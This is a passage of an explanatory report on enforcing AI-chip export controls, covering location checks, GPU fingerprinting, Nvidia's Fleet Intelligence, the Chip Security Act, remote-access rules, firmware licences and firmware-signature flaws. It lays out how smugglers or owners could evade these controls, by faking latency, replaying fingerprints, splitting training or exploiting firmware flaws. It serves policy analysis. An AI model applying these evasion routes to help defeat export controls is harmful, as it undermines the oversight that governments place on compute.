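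However, the check works only when a chip is installed, switched on and connected to a network. It can't locate chips in ports or warehouses, where smugglers often divert them. The register could partly make up for this by setting a date by which each exported chip must first reply. The dummies in the Super Micro case could never have replied, so officials would have had a reason to investigate before they visited the warehouse.

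### Fingerprints in place of keys

The check measures the distance to whatever holds the secret key. If an owner extracted the key from a chip, they could load it into an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer every challenge on time while the chip worked in China. The key is inside the processor, where it is hard to reach, but Nvidia did not design the key's protection to withstand advanced attacks by somebody with physical access.

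In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying a chip by tiny physical differences from manufacturing, which are unique to each chip and which an owner can't copy into another machine. An AI chip contains more than a hundred small processing units, and the method has them race to read a shared counter, each adding one to it. The first unit reads 0, the second reads 1, and so on. The order depends partly on the chip's physical differences, so the list of numbers that the units read acts as a fingerprint.

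With only three units, one chip might produce the list 1, 0, 2 and another the list 0, 2, 1. To compare them, the program adds up the differences between matching positions, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the first chip is tested again, comparing its new list with its old one should give a total close to zero. The real method repeats the race many times to get a much longer list.

An owner could record one fingerprint and replay it, so the landmark also sends a number called a seed. The seed controls which part of each unit joins the race and how long that part waits before starting, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. The manufacturer would run the test on every chip before sale, with many seeds, and store the fingerprints. The landmark would then choose an unused seed from that set and compare the chip's fingerprint with the one stored for that seed.

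Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. They ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's records and used the other two as later checks. The closest match in the records came from the correct chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they ran the check twice and kept the better match, they identified the correct chip every time.

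These results are good for such a simple method, but picking one chip out of 24 is far easier than distinguishing millions. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, heats up or is moved. They cannot rule out that an evader could imitate a chip's responses without having the chip, although they suggest that many different fingerprint tests would make this harder.

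The length of the test is a more immediate problem. A reply from Hong Kong reaches Singapore 26 milliseconds later than a local one, which is less than 1 per cent of the test's 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the chip run the test 1 per cent faster, for instance by raising its clock speed, could make a chip in Hong Kong appear to be in Singapore. Tee and Happel recognise that faster computation would let an evader move a chip some distance undetected, and their experiment measured how well the fingerprints identified chips, not how well they located them. The present test could show that a chip still existed and was connected. To show where the chip was, the test would have to be much shorter or its running time extremely predictable.

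Registration would also take time. A weekly check for five years would use 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would have to test each chip for about an hour and 40 minutes before selling it. That is practical for a $40,000 chip, but daily checks would require nearly 12 hours of testing per chip.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where chips are. The company introduced it in December 2025, mainly to help data centres monitor the temperature, use and faults of their chips. The owner installs a program called an agent on each server, which sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence Agent*, the program uses less than 1 per cent of the server's main processor and changes nothing on the system. It can also save its readings to a local file without sending them.

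Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company was developing a location check based on the delay in communicating with its servers, and that the check would appear first on Blackwell chips. According to Nvidia, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips can also attest to their identity through the service. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can run the agent only without attestation, according to Nvidia's installation instructions. For Hopper chips, Nvidia has to rely much more on software running on the owner's machine. A dishonest owner could alter what the agent reports, because its code is public and the owner controls the machine.

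On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is probably no more than a per cent or two of the world's AI computing power. The requirement should raise that share, but it doesn't apply to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, and a smuggler's front company could claim to be one.

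If the owner doesn't run the agent, the chip keeps working. Nvidia said when it launched the tool that its chips had no kill switches or hardware tracking. An owner could also run the agent on the servers that stayed in place but not on those that went abroad. Nvidia would notice only if it had a list of the chips that should be reporting, which is another reason to combine location checks with a register.

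Nvidia can, however, refuse to sell an uncooperative customer any more chips. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the Justice Department is investigating for possible smuggling, after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. Losing future supplies is a serious threat to a growing cloud company, which will need newer chips every year or two, but it matters much less to a front company set up for a single large order.

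### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group brought a matching bill to the House. It originally required chips to have a location check. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 is more flexible. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. The options include:

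- location checks based on signals from the chip
- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- certification by a company with headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, that it keeps secure control of the chips.

The committee's version also gave the department more time:

| Requirement | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism that can reliably show whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country | Within 180 days | Within one year |
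| Reports to BIS about possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms on exported chips | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones at the end of 2030, when chips exported in 2026 would be several generations old.

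The reporting duty may be the bill's most useful part. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, the company would have to tell BIS after allowing a reasonable time for repairs. An owner therefore could not avoid attention just by disconnecting a chip. But BIS would need a quick way to deal with innocent cases. If the low rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite is right, about 4,500 of every million exported chips would stop responding each year because of ordinary hardware failure, more than twice the number of checks of all kinds that BIS completed in 2025.

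Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which is a fair criticism after the Super Micro case. Rehman also regrets that the bill allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Such a record would resemble the register of exported chips that Fist and Grunewald proposed. Without one, officials would struggle to tell which chips had failed to report.

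The bill applies only to chips that go abroad, so a company could keep any number of chips in the United States without a mechanism. This leaves open the route that the smugglers in the Houston case used. Manufacturers could close much of the gap by putting the same firmware in every chip.

The bill also would not stop a chip from working if it were found in the wrong place. Under a clause quoted by CAIS Action Fund, nobody may interpret the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. CAIS Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause only prevents the Commerce Department from using this bill to demand such features. A manufacturer could still add them, and another law could require them. Representative Bill Foster,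 a cosponsor, plans to propose operating licences for chips next year.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

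Foster's account is believable because it fits what Nvidia has said publicly. In 2025 the company acknowledged that it could develop a way for chips to transmit limited data, including their location. Engineers have also built a basic prototype of the delay check for the H100. Trade associations have a better point when they say that nobody has tried the check at global scale, and that some data centres have no outside connection. The bill allows audits or certification for those sites. Software checks will also be easier to fool than protections built into the hardware, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes. It argues that they would still deter large projects, because the owner would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That is right if each chip's location has to be faked separately, but an owner who automated the process could repeat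 it across thousands of chips.

Cost is a weaker objection. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded that signals from the chip were the cheapest of the bill's options and the hardest to evade, according to Infobae's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected one part of the bill to cost companies less than $214 million a year. However, that estimate covers only companies that would have to supply information without needing an export licence. It leaves out the tracking mechanisms because the office does not count licence conditions as a mandate.

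The bill became much more likely to pass in the first week of December. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, had agreed the day before. People familiar with the talks said the text had changed very little. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. The attached bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the department could still choose the weaker method.

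### Remote customers

A chip can be where the register says it is while someone in a restricted country uses it remotely. A company in Beijing can rent a thousand H100s in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and train a model there. The chips would still respond to a nearby landmark server within a millisecond and pass the location check, which does not measure the customer's connection.

For years this was not clearly illegal. BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

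The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the same kind of score as in the MIRI treaty. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

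That is low compared with the thresholds for American reporting rules, but 750 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of top speed could still perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, almost as many as GPT-4 took to train. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, which makes it harder for a provider to split a customer's chips among several sites. A customer who rented smaller amounts from unrelated providers might still escape it.

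Chips that are already abroad can also need a licence. If a data centre in Thailand switches from local customers to Chinese ones, it needs a licence once it passes the threshold, even though the chips haven't moved (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting conditions.

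The new rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. Nvidia said in July that this bill could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard, but by the end of November the company was supporting legislation to strengthen the rule's legal basis.

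To enforce the rule, officials need to examine customers' contracts, payments and ownership. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could also examine how much computing capacity each cloud provider assigns to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective. Some host governments may collect useful information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

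Chips could report on the work they do, but this would be far more intrusive than reporting their location. An amendment to the Chip Security Act, published in June by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the Commerce Department look for ways to tell whether someone had illegally "accessed" a chip, as well as whether it had been diverted. One version of the bill mentioned "workload verification methods". A technology trade association objected, arguing in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that even hinting at such reports would make foreign buyers more worried about their privacy. Customer records already exist and are less alarming, but a Chinese company can rent chips through a shell company as easily as a smuggler can buy them through one.

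## Writing a limit into the chip's firmware

A chip that fails its location check keeps computing until somebody persuades or forces its owner to switch it off. With an offline licence, a chip would run only while its owner kept obtaining permission, and an official could stop it by not issuing the next licence.

CNAS and the research organisation RAND both proposed such licences in January 2024. James Petrie, whose later design for off-switches is described above, then worked out how to add the licences to existing chips with a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that might work, though only as a design on paper. Petrie wanted companies to be able to deploy it within a year, with little disturbance to approved owners, and to replace it later with more secure hardware that used the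 same licences.

### The licence and the countdown

The licence is a small file. It contains:

- the device ID, a permanent number that belongs to one chip
- the licence ID, which goes up by one with each new licence
- the allowance, measured in clock cycles
- the regulator's digital signature on all of this.

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that synchronizes a chip's parts. Petrie measures use in cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow how long the chip has been running. An owner can't get more work out of a licence by slowing the chip, since it then does less work per second.

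Suppose chip 4471 has already used its licence number 12 and the owner switches it on.

1. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. The regulator's public key is inside the firmware, so an owner can't substitute another key without spoiling that signature.
2. The chip looks in its memory for a licence that passes four tests. The device ID must be 4471, the licence ID must be higher than 12, the allowance must be a reasonable number (not a negative one, for example), and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
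3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no computing.
4. If licence 13 passes, the chip permanently records that number as used. It then adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and goes back to step 2.

In step 4, the chip records a licence as used before the allowance starts to run. If it did so only when the licence ran out, the owner could cut the power an hour before the end and use the same licence again. However, recording it first means that the owner loses the rest of the allowance whenever the chip loses power. To save the unused part, the chip would need rewritable memory that the owner could not alter.

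The regulator needs no live connection to the chip. The owner of a data centre with no outside network could collect the device IDs, email them to the regulator and carry the licences in on a memory stick. For the same reason, the regulator can't recall a licence after issuing it.

### How long a licence should last

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.75 billion cycles per second, it lasts about 6.6 days. The owner would need about 276 of these licences to run the chip for five years.

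The chip may not have room to record every licence it has used. Ordinary flash memory would be large enough, but the owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this, because the old copy would also have a genuine signature. Petrie therefore suggests using eFuses, tiny fuses in the chip that can't be repaired once blown. Chips already use this kind of one-way memory to stop older firmware from being reinstalled. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of fuses to spare.

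If it has 100 and each licence uses one, each licence has to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

| Length of licence | Clock cycles | Licences used in five years | Longest use after a refusal | With one spare licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 days | 10¹⁵ | 276 | 6.6 days | 13 days |
| 18 days | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 100 | 18 days | 37 days |
| 3 months | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 20 | 91 days | 183 days |
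| 1 year | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 | 365 days | 2 years |

Long licences are easier for owners, who have fewer renewals to arrange and face less risk from a failure at the licensing office. But they also delay the effect of a refusal to renew. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 90 days on 32,000 H100s, by the calculation used earlier for thresholds. An owner who had just received three-month licences for those chips could start the run on the day the regulator refused to issue any more, and still finish it.

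Owners could get the same result by saving up short licences. Petrie's licences have no expiry date, so five unused 18-day licences per chip would also be enough for the 90-day run. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences for a chip only after attestation that it has used its earlier ones. Regulators would still have to allow a spare licence, because otherwise a slow reply from the licensing office could halt a whole data centre. With 18-day licences and one spare, a defiant owner would have at most 37 days, well short of the 90 needed.

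Each time a chip loses power, it has to start a new licence and blow another fuse, so longer licences don't stop frequent shutdowns from using up the fuses. A chip that its owner switched off once a week for maintenance would use up 100 fuses in less than two years, even if each licence was valid for a year. It would then be permanently unusable unless the manufacturer had provided another way to authorise it.

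Petrie also describes another way, for chips without enough protected memory. At start-up the chip would generate a request containing a fresh random number, and the owner would send it to the regulator, who would sign it and send it back. The chip would then do a set amount of work before making a new request. An owner couldn't reuse an old reply or collect replies in advance, because each would match only one request. This looks like the better design for any chip with a network connection. However, every restart would depend on the regulator's server, which would have to be extremely reliable.

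Companies that keep their data centres offline to protect secrets would find such a limit harder to accept, because they would worry that secrets could leave with the data sent at each renewal. Petrie's later hardware design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also relies on random numbers, and each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of them per renewal, or a gigabyte for 100,000 chips.

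### What the H100 already has

Petrie lists the security features a chip would need and how important each is. The public evidence for the H100 comes mainly from an Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes and from RAND's analysis as Ansari summarises it.

| Feature | Purpose | Importance | Evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and rollback protection | Keep the licensing firmware in place | High | Nvidia's brief lists both |
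| Protected permanent memory | Store the device ID and the record of used licences | High | Rollback protection implies some, but the spare space is unknown |
| Attestation of firmware version and licence use | Show that the chip has the right firmware and that the owner isn't saving up licences | Medium | The chip supports attestation, but Nvidia would have to add licence use to it |
| Several independent meters | Reveal tampering with any one of them | Medium | The chip counts operations, data transfers and power use |
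| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveal or resist physical attacks | Medium | None in the brief as quoted |

Petrie concludes that the H100 seems to have every feature of high importance. The inference is reasonable but rests on two sentences in a product brief. Whether the simpler design is practical could also depend on the number of spare fuses, which is unknown. The existing meters are weaker than they appear in the table. Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari notes that they can be accessed through firmware interfaces, which makes them the weakest of the proposed metering designs against a hostile owner.

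Petrie, who did not have access to the private details of the chips, estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Only the chip's designer could realistically do this work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) agrees that existing chips might accept firmware that needs periodic authorisation, but notes that the designs are secret and that secure boot would reject any firmware the manufacturer had not signed. A university laboratory could write a licensing program, but couldn't install it on an H100 without Nvidia's help.

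Nobody appears to have published a working firmware limit for an AI chip. In April 2026 Ansari classed on-chip meters, off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie's estimate of three months may still be right, since no law has required Nvidia to try and the company has publicly opposed kill switches.

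The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which keeps some functions of a processor locked until the customer buys a licence. RAND noted its resemblance to a firmware limit. Intel's product shows that customers will accept licences in a chip when they get something for their money. It is much weaker evidence that a lock would hold against a government or a rich company with the chip in its own laboratory.

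### Limiting the amount of work

Petrie's licence distinguishes approved chips from unapproved ones but doesn't restrict what an approved owner does, so several proposals add finer limits. Ansari rates a mechanism "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear way to build it.

| Limit | What it can tell apart | What it misses | Ansari's rating |
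|---|---|---|---|
| On-off licence | Approved and unapproved chips | Anything an approved owner does | Requires R&D |
| Cap on total operations | Heavy and light use of a chip | Whether chips are working together | Requires R&D |
| Limit on linked chips | Large and small clusters | Jobs split over slow connections | Speculative inside the chip, near-term in outside equipment |
| Detection of forbidden work | Training and other work | Disguised jobs, and forbidden training that resembles permitted training | Deployable with cooperative owners, near-term with evasive ones |

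A cap on operations resembles Petrie's countdown but counts the arithmetic the chip performs, so an idle chip uses none of its allowance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a chip shut down or slow severely when it reaches its licensed total. Such a cap fits laws that define a large training run by its number of operations.

However, those laws count operations across a whole training run, while the firmware counts them on one chip. In a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations on 32,000 H100s, each chip performs about 3 × 10²¹. A chip that answers customers' questions at the same speed for 90 days reaches the same total, so the meters can't show that 32,000 chips have been training one model.

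A regulator could instead limit each owner to a total number of operations too small for a forbidden run, but this would be very expensive for honest owners. If a company with 1,000 H100s had a limit of 10²⁴ operations a year, each chip could perform 10²¹. That would take 29 days at the usual 40 per cent of top speed, and the chips would have to stand idle for the other 11 months. An operation cap is therefore better suited to a treaty that aims to slow all AI development than to a law aimed at a few dangerous projects.

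Designers also have to choose what happens at the limit. In RAND's version, a chip without a valid licence falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The owner could still save work and diagnose faults, so wrongly refusing a licence would do less damage. But 32,000 H100s at 1 per cent are as fast as 320 at full speed, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. A regulator worried about runs of that size would need a lower fallback speed or a complete halt.

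### Limiting the number of linked chips

A limit on connections addresses the operation cap's main weakness by restricting how many chips can cooperate at high speed. RAND's version, called a fixed set, would let each chip exchange data quickly only with a group chosen in advance. One proposal from a BIS request for comment would have allowed less than 1 gigabyte per second to any chip outside the group. The alternative is the adjustable cap described earlier, in which chips check each other's identities and a regulator can change the permitted number.

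Fixed sets are simpler, but chips fail, and a set that can't accept replacements shrinks over time. If the owner can add a replacement, the same procedure may also let them add an extra chip. The adjustable cap avoids this problem but requires more of the hardware, which may not be able to determine the size of the whole cluster because a chip or network switch detects only the devices directly connected to it.

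O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and issuing only enough keys for the permitted number. The H100 has circuits to encrypt data exchanged with its host computer, but it would probably need more to encrypt traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between chips. Without those circuits, chips could occasionally authenticate each other instead, which would be less secure.

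The permitted number of linked chips is also hard to set. Nvidia already sells racks that link 72 chips, and customers use linked chips to run large models as well as to train them. A limit of 16 would therefore interfere with a lot of ordinary work, while a limit of several thousand would permit very large training runs.

The biggest problem is that an evader may not need fast connections. The BIS proposal's limit of one gigabyte per second (8 gigabits per second) is about a fiftieth of the speed of a modern data-centre link, so it would badly slow ordinary training. But it is 80 times as fast as the internet connections in Rahman's simulation of split training runs. An owner who split training in the same way could join many permitted groups into one large run without breaking the limit.

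An owner could also tamper with a few chips and use them to carry combined results between groups. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this makes the limit easier to defeat than a mechanism the owner has to break on every chip. An offline licence is better in this respect, because breaking the lock on ten chips gives an owner only ten working chips.

### Recognising a forbidden kind of work

Ideally, a regulator would stop only dangerous work. For that, the firmware would have to infer from the chip's activity what the owner was doing.

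RAND considered what each available meter might reveal about a chip's work. Heavy traffic between chips suggests a job spread over many of them, and traffic to the host computer may come from loading training data or saving copies of a model. Cycle counts and electricity use show only how busy the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues add that the largest training runs have a recognisable pattern, in which many chips work steadily near top speed and exchange data in regular bursts.

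These clues work well when nobody is trying to hide. Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that sort jobs by measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use, identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The measurements came from an academic computing centre.

That accuracy is good enough to choose jobs for a human to examine, but not to stop them automatically. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden, and the classifier misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and also flag about 50 lawful ones. If the firmware halted every flagged job, about five out of six halts would be mistakes.

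An evader would make the results worse by adding useless calculations to blur the pattern or by dividing the job among several data centres. Ansari says that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against this kind of evasion, yet rates a version that could withstand it as near-term, which seems optimistic. The higher rating for ordinary classification depends on a cooperative cloud company collecting the measurements, whereas firmware would have to work in a chip that a hostile owner controls.

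Even perfect measurements might not be enough, because permitted and forbidden jobs can use the same arithmetic. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A chip told to multiply 3 by 4, multiply 2 by 5, and add the results will get 22 whether the job is to design a medicine or a weapon. Training leaves extra signs, because the chips also have to calculate corrections to the model and share them. But in some modern training, a model generates many answers and then learns from the best, so much of that work looks like serving customers.

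The most important distinction is often between two training runs. A model that predicts useful proteins and one that predicts dangerous toxins could be the same size, use the same number of chips and produce the same pattern of traffic. They would differ in their data and purpose, which the meters don't measure. According to Ansari, earlier research found that nobody could yet verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data. Protected computing areas inside the chips may eventually help, but those on current AI chips don't support jobs that use several chips, and a large training run uses thousands.

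An approved list avoids the need to recognise every forbidden job. In the workload approval that Scher and Thiergart describe, an official examines and signs each job in advance, and the chip runs only signed jobs. They rate this as moderately feasible and two to five years away. The chip only has to check a signature, but the official's task becomes much harder. Developers change their programs constantly, and the official might need to see a company's most valuable methods to judge whether a job was safe. Approving every job might be tolerable for a few of the world's largest training runs, but not for everyday use of millions of chips.

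The plain licence is therefore the most practical of these limits for a first version. It is crude, but the chip has to measure only its own use, and a regulator can use evidence the chip can't collect, such as contracts, inspections and the register, to decide whether to renew the licence.

### Foster's licensing bill

American legislation may move in this direction. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster said in a November 2026 interview that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced AI chips. Each chip's licence would be verified before the chip could connect. The bill's text is not yet public.

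Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, has wanted this for some time. In early May 2025 he planned a bill that would have directed regulators to make rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up without a proper export licence (Reuters, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). Reuters described preventing startup as technically harder than tracking. The Chip Security Act, which reached the House later that month, covered only tracking (Reuters, 2025).

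Suppose an owner secretly moves servers from Singapore to Hong Kong. If the chips needed 18-day operating licences and the owner had no spare licences, a regulator could refuse to renew, and the servers would stop within 18 days. Under the Chip Security Act, by contrast, the chips would keep working even if officials discovered the move, as Infobae notes. Nvidia's latest export safeguards also leave delivered chips running. They include limits on the types and numbers of chips it exports and checks at customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

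With licensing, the regulator still has to track chips to know which renewals to refuse. The owner in Hong Kong could keep applying as if the servers were in Singapore, and a regulator that checked only the device IDs would keep approving the renewals. A better rule would be to renew a licence only if the chip had recently passed a location check. For data centres with no outside connection, an inspection could replace the check.

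Foster's bill will also have to define what it means for a chip to "connect". If the law required a check only when a chip joined the internet, an owner could avoid it by training a model on a private network inside one building. With a countdown like Petrie's, the chip's permission would run out even on that private network.

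## Stopping the owner from replacing the firmware

Secure boot can stop an owner from removing any of these limits by replacing the chip's firmware. The chip checks the firmware's signature and won't run an altered version, so an owner who installed one without the limit would have a chip that does nothing, which is worse than a limited one. Replacing the firmware works only if the chip doesn't check signatures or the owner has a way past the check.

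Nvidia's H100 checks signatures at several stages. The company has published little about them, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the order together from patents, public driver code and their own experiments:

1. A small security processor inside the H100 starts from permanent code, which checks the signature on that processor's firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it too.
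2. The driver, a program on the server, hands over a loader for the processor that manages the rest of the H100.
3. The security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the loader and starts it.
4. The loader checks the signature on the main management firmware and starts that.

The owner's server stores and delivers some of these files, but an edited file should fail the next check. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could rewrite the chip's firmware memory and unplug the chip from the server. They found weaknesses in how the H100 exchanges data with the main processor and reported them to Nvidia, but they list no way to bypass the signature checks. This is only mildly reassuring, because they mainly studied how well the chip protects data, and most of Nvidia's firmware is secret.

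Altered firmware can run under five conditions:

| Condition | What the owner needs | Main defence | Can the manufacturer repair it after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature check | Ordinary access and programming skill, at little cost | Build the check into the chip | Rarely, because the check has to start from permanent code |
| A flaw in the checking code | Administrator's access, and either long expert research or a copy of somebody else's | Independent testing before sale | Often, if the owner installs an update. Flaws in permanent code are much harder to repair |
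| An older, flawed version that the chip still accepts | The old file and knowledge of its flaw, at little cost once the flaw is public | Rollback protection | Yes, by raising the chip's counter, if the owner installs the update |
| A stolen or misused signing key | A way into the manufacturer's systems, or a corrupt employee | Closely guarded keys, and several people to approve each signature | Only on chips that receive an instruction to reject the key |
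| Physical interference | The chip itself, and anything from second-hand parts to a specialist laboratory | Tamper-resistant hardware | Usually not |

A regulator could refuse to approve new chips that don't check firmware signatures. Older chips, or chips from manufacturers outside the scheme, may not check them, in which case the owner can replace the firmware.

### The flaw in AMD's microcode

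A recent example of faulty checking code comes from AMD's main processors, which are not AI chips but use the same kind of protection. AMD signs updates to the processor's microcode, the firmware that controls how it carries out each instruction, and the processor is supposed to reject any other updates. Researchers at Google got round this check and loaded updates that AMD had not signed, according to MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025). They told AMD in September 2024 and published the flaw in February 2025.

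In the toy example of RSA signatures, editing the file changed its fingerprint from 4 to 5, so the old signature failed. The AMD flaw in effect let an attacker adjust the edited file until its fingerprint was 4 again. AMD's genuine signature then matched the edited file, so the attacker didn't need AMD's private key.

This was possible because AMD's way of calculating fingerprints was safe only while a key inside the processor stayed secret. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google team's explanation that every processor using the method needed the same key. Anyone who extracted the key from one processor could defeat the check on all the others. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists AMD server processors from five generations, Zen 1 to Zen 5, as affected.

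AMD rated the flaw as high severity and said an attacker would need administrator rights on the machine. That requirement makes an attack by outsiders harder, but the owner of a data centre already has those rights. AMD also said it had received no reports of anyone using the attack.

AMD found a way to repair processors it had already sold, although the faulty code was in permanent memory that it could not rewrite. Its update loads a corrected check early in start-up, before anyone can try to install false microcode. AMD sent the update to its customers 83 days after Google's report. Computer makers then had to pass it on, and the full repair requires a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. In April 2026, more than a year after the flaw became public, Ubuntu was still preparing some older versions of its operating system to work with the new signature format.

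An owner who wants to keep the flaw can leave the old BIOS in place. AMD lets a customer who rents a protected part of a server request an attestation showing whether the owner has installed the repair. A chip regulator could request a similar attestation and refuse to renew the licence of any chip with outdated firmware. But if the owner had already used the flaw to remove the limit, the chip would keep working without a licence.

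### Flaws in Nvidia's own products

Nvidia's products have also had firmware flaws. In August 2026 the company published security fixes for DGX Spark, its small desktop AI computer (Son, 2026, *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark*). One of the flaws, in the system firmware, might let a privileged user run their own code (INCIBE, 2026, *CVE-2026-47626*). The Hacker News reported in 2025 that two flaws in Super Micro's server-management firmware could have let malicious firmware past the signature check. A regulator should therefore be wary of putting a limit in the server instead of the chip.

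Limits inside Nvidia's chips are not secure either. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes unlocking the full computing speed of a restricted Nvidia card.

Some other recent attacks, on Nvidia graphics cards, are less relevant here than their headlines suggest, because they give an outsider powers that the owner already has and don't replace signed firmware. GPUBreach corrupts the card's memory so that an ordinary program can take over the whole computer. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reports on a similar attack, GPUThor, which casts doubt on the error correction that Nvidia had recommended as a defence. These attacks are a serious problem for cloud companies with untrustworthy customers.

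### Altered firmware is harder to hide than to run

An owner who gets altered firmware to run may still fail attestation, because the H100 derives the key that signs its attestations partly from the firmware's fingerprint. The chip calculates this fingerprint, called a measurement, before it starts the firmware, and combines it with a secret that the factory burned into that particular chip.

Suppose the chip's secret is 20, the genuine firmware's fingerprint is 4, and the chip adds them to get its signing key, 24. If the owner edits the firmware and the fingerprint becomes 5, the key becomes 25, and the chip's attestations no longer match the key the regulator expects. The real calculation is much more complicated, so that nobody can work backwards from the key to the secret.

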